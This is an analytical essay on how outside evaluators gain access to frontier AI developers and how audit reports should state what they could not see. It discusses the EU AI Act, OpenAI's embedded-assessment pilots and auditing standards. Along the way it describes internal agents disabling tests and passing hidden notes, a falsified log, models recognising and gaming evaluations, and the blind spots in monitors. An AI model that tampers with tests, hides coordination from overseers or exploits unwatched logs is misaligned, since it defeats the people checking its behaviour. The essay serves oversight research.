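Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the least the Code allows and could suit a minor update. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers now, because ordinary safeguards can handle its risks. They knew of no closed model that outside evaluators had tested with white-box access, so they treat AL3 as an experiment. AL3 might suit a model with a large jump in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

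The levels mostly describe access rather than time. The paper attributes AL1's weakness partly to short evaluations, but it sets the same minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2. The match with the Code is also the researchers' own interpretation, and they accept that others may read it differently.

A bigger limitation for the build-tool example is that no access level includes logs of the developer's own use of its models. At AL3, the auditor would learn how the developer's agent software works and might be able to build a copy of the tool. That would be a real improvement on 5,000 API tasks, but the copy could lack whatever leads the agent to switch tests off. The levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, so an auditor with the highest level could still be unable to see what an agent did last month.

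### Legal powers to demand access

The Code applies only to developers that sign it. The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if a developer's documents do not settle whether it complies with the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that withholds access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

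METR and Apollo Research cannot use these powers unless the Commission appoints them. It is also unclear how far the powers cover models that a company uses only in-house, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to give any evaluator access, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. No US federal law gives outside evaluators a right of access either, so evaluators in the United States depend on what developers choose to offer.

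### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators much more access. Their heads, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies with the same access as an employee, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The offer followed the Hugging Face attack and a wave of public alarm about AI.

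Within a week, AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The signatories asked developers to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let those organisations publish their disagreements. They said evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings. The News International reports that they also wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and tools as the company's own assessors, a direct line to its board, and protection from retaliation.

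Three days later, the research centre GovAI published Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. It covers seven choices for developers and evaluators: the scope of an assessment, how evaluators gather information, how long they stay, when they come, the terms of engagement, what they disclose, and how they escalate a concern. The paper recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that evaluators start with the alignment of models, the monitoring of agents that developers use internally, and the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents.

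OpenAI set out its own terms for outside assessors on September 22, naming four areas and seven principles, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is well justified when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. It is much harder to justify when the finding is that a model has already misbehaved inside the company, because publishing that would not give attackers anything to exploit.

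### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for secure on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms from the assessors' side.

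| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Some limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire | How training runs affect models, using their internals | Model internals | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
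| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its monitors missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |

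This is far more than most outside evaluators have had. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, a kind of access that Charnock and colleagues listed in January as beyond current practice. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo and Transluce will have access to unreleased models. With comparable access to the right training run in May, METR might have seen agents leaving notes for one another. However, the agreements do not seem to focus on the security permissions of internal agents, although GovAI's researchers had recommended doing so and weak controls helped the agents reach Hugging Face.

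### Whether this is employee-like access

Altman had promised "employee-like access" on September 12. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a different set of commitments, and Mowshowitz thinks that claim is plausible.

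Restrictions on talking to staff drew particular criticism. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

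These restrictions would matter a great deal in an investigation like the one in August. An assessor who studied only the model could not discover that OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' message board in May, because the evidence would be in messages between employees and in their memories. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

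OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and said it included some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

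Starting with limited access is a reasonable way to deal with the security risks, since a company can extend access as it learns whom it can trust. It is less clear why security requires OpenAI to join a conversation that an employee starts with an assessor who has already passed its screening. An employee with a safety complaint might well decide not to talk to the assessor if OpenAI has to be present.

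The dispute has since intensified. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that an embedded assessment on such narrow terms would not be credible. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training".

Apollo's plan shows why such a narrow scope is a problem. Three of the four claims Apollo is assessing are claims of absence: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, and that models have not attempted it during internal use. An assessor can refute any of these with a single clear case, even from a small part of the records. To support them, Apollo would have to search most of the places where a case might be and find nothing. A search of one part of one model's training could barely support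 the third claim.

Limits on publication can also weaken a null result. Transluce is allowed to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house, but not to publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious problem, which is equally likely to be in a released model or an internal one, and Transluce would find it 60% of the time. If Transluce finds nothing, and assuming it never raises false alarms, the committee can lower its estimate to 4.3%. The public would hear of the problem only if it were in a released model, so a real problem has only a 30% chance of reaching them. They should therefore lower their estimate only to 7.2%.

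Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it may also keep a true account out of the report if employees' memories are the only evidence for it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### Whether closeness costs independence

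Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices, on its equipment and with its permission. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of them were already close to the industry. It traces shared funders, overlapping boards and people who have moved between AI companies and the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, the head of one member organisation used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

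Bak-Coleman also compares embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In the United States, those inspectors work for the government, and a plant's owner cannot decline to have them back, a protection that embedded evaluators lack.

Transluce will report the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that nothing in the standard stops a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. A rule against such pressure would be hard to write, because a developer can decline to renew an invitation without giving a reason.

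According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire does not put OpenAI's money first, but most people would want to know about a possible sale before relying on an assessor's favourable report. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which may be useful without being an audit.

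None of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding, and there is some evidence against it. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, Transluce does not accept payment for its pilot, and Apollo's head of research publicly criticised OpenAI during Apollo's own pilot. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that concern about future access had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting.

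An assessor's independence matters more for null results than for positive ones. If an assessor reports that an agent falsified a log, the developer can dispute the claim and others can examine the evidence, but if it reports finding nothing, outsiders usually cannot repeat the search and must trust that it looked hard. A regulator with its own right of access would have less reason to fear losing that access, although its staff might still hope for jobs in the industry.

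### Whether a few insiders replace many outsiders

Developers have limited staff time for evaluators, so they might give four organisations extensive access and everyone else less. Transluce says embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other kinds of transparency and oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers. There is no clear sign yet that OpenAI has cut anyone off because of the pilots, but outsiders had little access to begin with.

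Having many outside evaluators helps find problems that anyone can trigger through an API. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of finding a strange behaviour, and their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will find it. One embedded team with a 50% chance would do worse. In practice, groups that use the same methods tend to miss the same things, so it helps to have groups with different methods. For the build tool, the ten outside groups have no chance, because none of them can reach it. Developers therefore need to admit embedded teams without reducing outside access.

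### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that this new access produces useful results. It is too early to learn this from the pilots, since Transluce's was due to begin only in early December and Apollo's runs for four months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

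Even with good access, assessors on a six-week visit could easily miss things in a large number of transcripts. As a positive control, they could ask someone at OpenAI to hide a few realistic cases of subversion in the records before the search begins.

Which records evaluators receive also matters. For the first stage of Apollo's assessment, OpenAI lists its monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged. To judge whether models attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would also need a random sample of sessions that raised no flag, because any subversion the monitors missed would be in those sessions. METR's agreement comes closer. It includes a search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it gives METR access to transcripts as well as monitoring records, but it covers only a single training run.

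## How audit reports should state what was not visible

Evaluators who see only one training run, or only the models a developer selects, have to say so in their reports, or readers will assume they saw everything relevant. Financial auditors have detailed rules for reporting such gaps, because companies often cannot or will not produce all the evidence an auditor wants.

### Qualified and disclaimed opinions

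A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts as a whole are fair. If the auditor can't get enough evidence about part of the accounts, even by other means, ISA 705, an international auditing standard, requires the auditor to consider how serious an undetected error in that part could be.

Suppose a company owns a stake in a foreign business that refuses to show the auditor its books. An error in the stake's value could be material, meaning large enough to influence a reader's decisions, but would affect only a few lines of the accounts. The auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence and explaining what was missing.

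If the auditor could check neither the company's stock of goods nor the money its customers owe, any errors could be pervasive, affecting the accounts as a whole. The auditor then has to disclaim an opinion, which means stating that they do not express one. They usually may not highlight other matters they examined closely, because readers might take this as partial approval. An auditor who disclaims an opinion, or qualifies one for missing evidence, is not saying that the company made an error. An auditor who has the evidence and finds the accounts badly wrong gives an adverse opinion instead.

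If the company's managers caused the gap, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction and, if they refuse, tell the board. If the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practical and legal. A related standard, ISA 210, generally forbids auditors to accept a job if they can see in advance that management's restrictions would force a disclaimer. AI evaluators often accept narrow access because the alternative is no access, but Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 when it had too little time.

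These rules fit the build-tool example quite well. If the question is whether the agent disables tests anywhere, an auditor with only an API key would have to disclaim an opinion. An auditor who had searched every log except the build tool's might give a qualified opinion, though even that could be too favorable if the build tool is the most likely place for tampering.

However, AI auditors can avoid a qualification by narrowing the question. If the contract covers only whether the model tampers with tests sent through the API, 5,000 clean tasks support an unqualified answer, and the report need not mention the build tool. Financial auditors are less able to do this because accounting rules determine what a company's accounts must include.

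Apollo Research has proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims made by the developer. This would help show what the audit did not cover. If the developer claims that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use, an evaluator who has seen only one training run would have to report that most of the claim is untested.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

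Auditors also check subjects other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. The standard for this work, ISAE 3000, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively, for example that the emissions figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

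"We found no evidence of hidden aims" has the same negative form as an auditor's limited-assurance conclusion. But the auditor must also summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a fuller engagement would have provided, while AI evaluators are not required to do either.

Limited assurance lowers s, the chance that the auditor notices visible evidence. The gaps that lead to a qualified or disclaimed opinion instead lower v, the chance that the evidence is visible at all.

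### What evaluation reports leave out

AI evaluators could at least use a common checklist. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Audit Cards* after reviewing 25 papers on evaluation. It covers six kinds of information and asks evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The researchers then scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025. For each kind of information, a report received 2 points for full information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

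| Kind of information | Examples | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Expertise, background | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | Model or whole system, purpose, when the findings expire | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | Test set-up, meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Type of access, safeguards on or off, time, computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | How the auditors were chosen, who paid them | 0.15 |
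| Review and communication | Independent checks, corrections, a plain summary | 1.10 |

Only seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' access or other resources, and those gave minimal information. Many of the 20 were developers' papers about their own models, for which outside access was not an issue, which partly explains the low number. But only three of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes gave this information.

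The reports scored 1.30 on average for limitations, higher than for any of the six kinds of information. Yet five of the eight reports with full marks for limitations gave no information on access. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluators usually discussed limitations in general terms, without connecting them to particular choices of method. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

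The scores measure how fully evaluators reported, not how well they tested. A report that said nobody had reviewed it, and justified this, would get full marks for review. Reporting has also improved in places since the survey. At the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR lists what OpenAI gave it.

Staufer and colleagues looked at 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies, and found only two that required or recommended reporting on auditors' access and resources: the EU's AI Act, counted together with a draft of its Code of Practice, and the International AI Safety Report. None of the six company policies did.

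### Tying confidence to access

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard for a narrower subject, tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities. Under this standard, the reports that accompany a model should state what each test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results affected decisions. The paper draws on consultations with 23 experts and includes a three-page template.

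STREAM concerns what the reader of a report can see, and it has no scale of auditor access. A developer may have complete access to its own model, but if its report omits how hard the testers tried to draw out an ability, outsiders cannot tell how much a failure to find that ability means. They are in a similar position to an auditor with an API key, who also has to judge a model from whatever the developer makes available.

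Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that link confidence directly to the auditor's access. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the company's systems, procedures and risks as a whole.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
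- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

No audit published today can therefore rule out the possibility that the developer seriously misled the auditor. A level printed next to the conclusion would convey this quickly to bank staff who are choosing a model and may never read the methods section. But the report also needs to estimate how likely the auditor was to detect a problem, because the level does not provide this. Two auditors with the same access could differ greatly in how well they search, and an auditor with AAL-2 access might still lack a crucial set of logs.

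Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid. When an important assumption stops being true, the finding should lapse automatically. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them.

### What evaluators now disclose

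METR puts a note on independence at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report, so readers learn at once that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. But the warning that OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions is in a footnote, where many readers will miss it.

The footnote adds that METR can freely publish anything that depends only on information now public. It also describes an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions, which is weaker protection than a contract.

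Before Apollo Research started its embedded pilot at OpenAI, OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model's subversive reasoning. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

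Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Without that right, a developer might remove a caveat along with the confidential information it mentions, and readers would think the auditor had no reservations.

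Transluce will publish what additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is close to a financial auditor's account of restrictions management imposed. It can't cover records Transluce didn't know existed, but readers will at least see what OpenAI refused.

The right to explain redactions matters because OpenAI's right to request them is broad. In its open letter, AI Evaluator Forum wanted redactions to be time-limited and to protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could describe most of what an embedded evaluator sees. It may be difficult to explain a redaction without revealing what was removed, but even a note that OpenAI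 removed the main evidence for a conclusion would let readers know how much they have to take on trust.

Developers have also begun to recommend what evaluators should report. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends stating the claim a test supports, its content, the exact system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks on whether the result is valid. These checks should cover cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, deliberate underperformance, and answers the model might have seen in training.

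Much of this advice would make null results about capability more informative. In hacking tests by the UK institute, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says a report should then present the score as a lower bound, not as the limit of the model's ability. It makes a similar point about the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. A model may fail at a long task in a simple harness but finish it in one that saves its progress.

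The playbook is less useful for null results about behaviour. In a footnote, OpenAI says it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. The playbook's list covers the tools available to the model but not the records available to the evaluator. An auditor could complete every item for the 5,000 coding tasks without mentioning that they had no access to the build tool's logs.

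### How caveats get lost

A caveat in an evaluator's report helps the public only if developers and journalists pass it on. Two null results illustrate what can happen.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol included Apollo Research's comparison of the model with older models and named them. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and did not find evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the older models.

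Forkast then reported the finding in almost the same words but attributed it to OpenAI instead of the outside evaluator that made it. This mistake makes the result look weaker than it was, since readers reasonably discount what a company says about its own product. Forkast kept the words "substantially" and "than tested baselines" but did not name the baseline models in that sentence. It did not treat the finding as proof of safety, and warned that a model able to recognise a test can adjust its behaviour.

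Apollo's summary didn't describe Apollo's access, so nobody along this chain removed that information. Access was also one of the least reported items in the survey by Staufer and colleagues, so many caveats about access may be missing from the start.

The other result comes from a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo trained models such as o3 to scheme less. OpenAI announced the study directly, not through a system card. The training cut covert actions in tests from about 13% to 0.4%, but the models often recognised the tests, and the researchers showed that this recognition lowered the rate. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* kept this caveat and explained that the models might have learned how to behave in tests instead of learning to follow the rules.

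Another news report, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*, passed on the more reassuring statement that OpenAI had no evidence that models in use today could suddenly "flip a switch" and start scheming in significantly harmful ways. The report also noted that the new training was imperfect and that scheming was a future risk. But the statement does not mention any search that could have found such evidence. A model like this would behave well until it started scheming, so ordinary tests of its present behaviour would give the same results whether or not the danger was real.

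OpenAI did better with another null result in its playbook, reporting both the good result and a reason to doubt it. Apollo had tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model answered 100% of the questions correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6% in another. OpenAI also reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought its alignment was being tested in 52% of the samples, compared with none of the control samples.

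These cases are too few to show how often caveats disappear, but in the Forkast case, the limits inside the sentence survived and the details around it were lost. Evaluators would therefore be wise to put the most important limit in the same sentence as the result.

### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose an evaluator has written, "We found no evidence of hidden aims." A full statement might read as follows. All the details are invented.

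> From March 2 to March 27, four of us held 12,000 conversations with the release version of the model through an API and read its raw chain of thought, looking for signs that it secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. We found none. To test our method, we examined 20 altered copies of the model. The developer had trained a hidden aim into ten of them and harmless habits into the others, and did not tell us which were which. We identified six of the ten hidden aims and raised no false alarms. We therefore expect to find about 60% of hidden aims like these, though the true figure could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. We would probably find fewer aims that arose in ordinary training or that need a trigger we did not guess. The model wrote that it might be in a test in 9% of conversations, and may have suspected it more often. We did not have the model's activations, its training data,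 earlier checkpoints or records of its use inside the company. We asked for the internal records and the developer declined, so we express no opinion on how the model behaves inside the company. Further training, new tools or a new system prompt would make this result out of date. We would withdraw it if internal records showed the model acting covertly against instructions, or if new evidence showed that it recognises our tests much more often than its output indicates.

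A reader can use this to calculate the chance that a hidden aim remains after an audit finds none. If the chance was 10% before the audit, a detection probability of 60% with no false alarms lowers it to 4.3%. Across the plausible range of detection probabilities, the result is between 1.3% and 7.6%. These figures apply to aims that would show up in conversations through the API. If the reader thinks half of all hidden aims would appear only in the company's internal systems, the overall detection probability falls to 30% and the remaining chance rises to 7.2%.

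The paragraph on detection takes the most work to produce, because the evaluator has to obtain altered copies of the model and repeat the investigation on them. An evaluator who cannot do this should write, "We have not measured how often our method finds hidden aims." This is less useful than a measured rate, but it keeps readers from assuming that the rate is high.

The sentence about suspected tests also needs its second half, because Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise a test.

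Most readers will want a shorter statement. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers have little time for these reports and often read them only at a high level. The summary could say, "Through the API, using tests that caught six of ten planted aims, we found no hidden aims, but we could not examine the model's use inside the company." A journalist could still cut the sentence after "no hidden aims", but only deliberately.

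### Whether caveats become boilerplate

Critics may object that evaluators will soon copy the same caveats into every report and readers will skip them. The survey by Staufer and colleagues partly supports this objection, since most evaluators acknowledged limitations but described them only in general terms.

Financial auditors' clean reports used to be nearly identical from one company to the next. Since 2016, international standards have required auditors of listed companies to describe the matters that needed most attention in that particular audit. An AI evaluator can similarly check whether a caveat would be equally true of any other audit. "Our tests cannot rule out all hidden aims" would apply to any audit, whereas "The developer declined our request for the internal records" and a measured detection rate of six in ten are specific to the audit being reported.

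Disclosing a problem can also become a substitute for fixing it. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence, requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company they assess owns them, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. An evaluator could disclose everything and still be a poor choice. Similarly, when auditors honestly report that logs were missing, readers still don't know what those logs contain.

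People are more likely to heed caveats that have consequences. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a company's annual accounts if the auditor has qualified or disclaimed the opinion for lack of evidence. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart go much further. They argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that they have considered all the important threats and drawn out the model's full abilities, and that development should stop if they can't.

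Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict version of their rule might halt most frontier development. A regulator or large customer could start with a milder rule and treat a question as untested if the auditor disclaims an opinion on it. A developer that wanted credit for safe internal use would then have a reason to show the auditor its internal records.

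Fuller reporting also takes time, which is a burden for small organisations. But listing the access they received should take them very little time, because they already know what it was.

### Whether listing blind spots helps attackers

A more serious objection is that reporting what auditors missed could help people exploit those gaps. If an evaluator writes that nobody tested the model's safeguards in a certain language, someone may try to get around them in that language.

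The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes general principles for what to disclose. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators should clearly state what a test was for and how they ran it, but practise "selective disclosure" by withholding sensitive details such as chemical, biological or cyber test data and methods for getting past safeguards. Keeping test data private also stops developers from training on it, deliberately or by accident.

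Evaluators can often disclose a gap without explaining how to exploit it. For example, they can tell customers that they did not test the safeguards in every language the model supports, and send the list of untested languages to the developer. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend a redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public version should state that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusion. Once the developer has closed the gap, the evaluator can publish the rest.

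Keeping a blind spot secret is harder to justify when it exists because the developer withheld something. The developer already knows what it withheld, and outside attackers usually can't reach it either. In the build-tool example, attackers could do nothing with the statement "we did not have the build tool's logs." A later version of the agent might learn from the published report that no outsider reads those logs and benefit from knowing it, but the developer could prevent this by letting the auditor read them.
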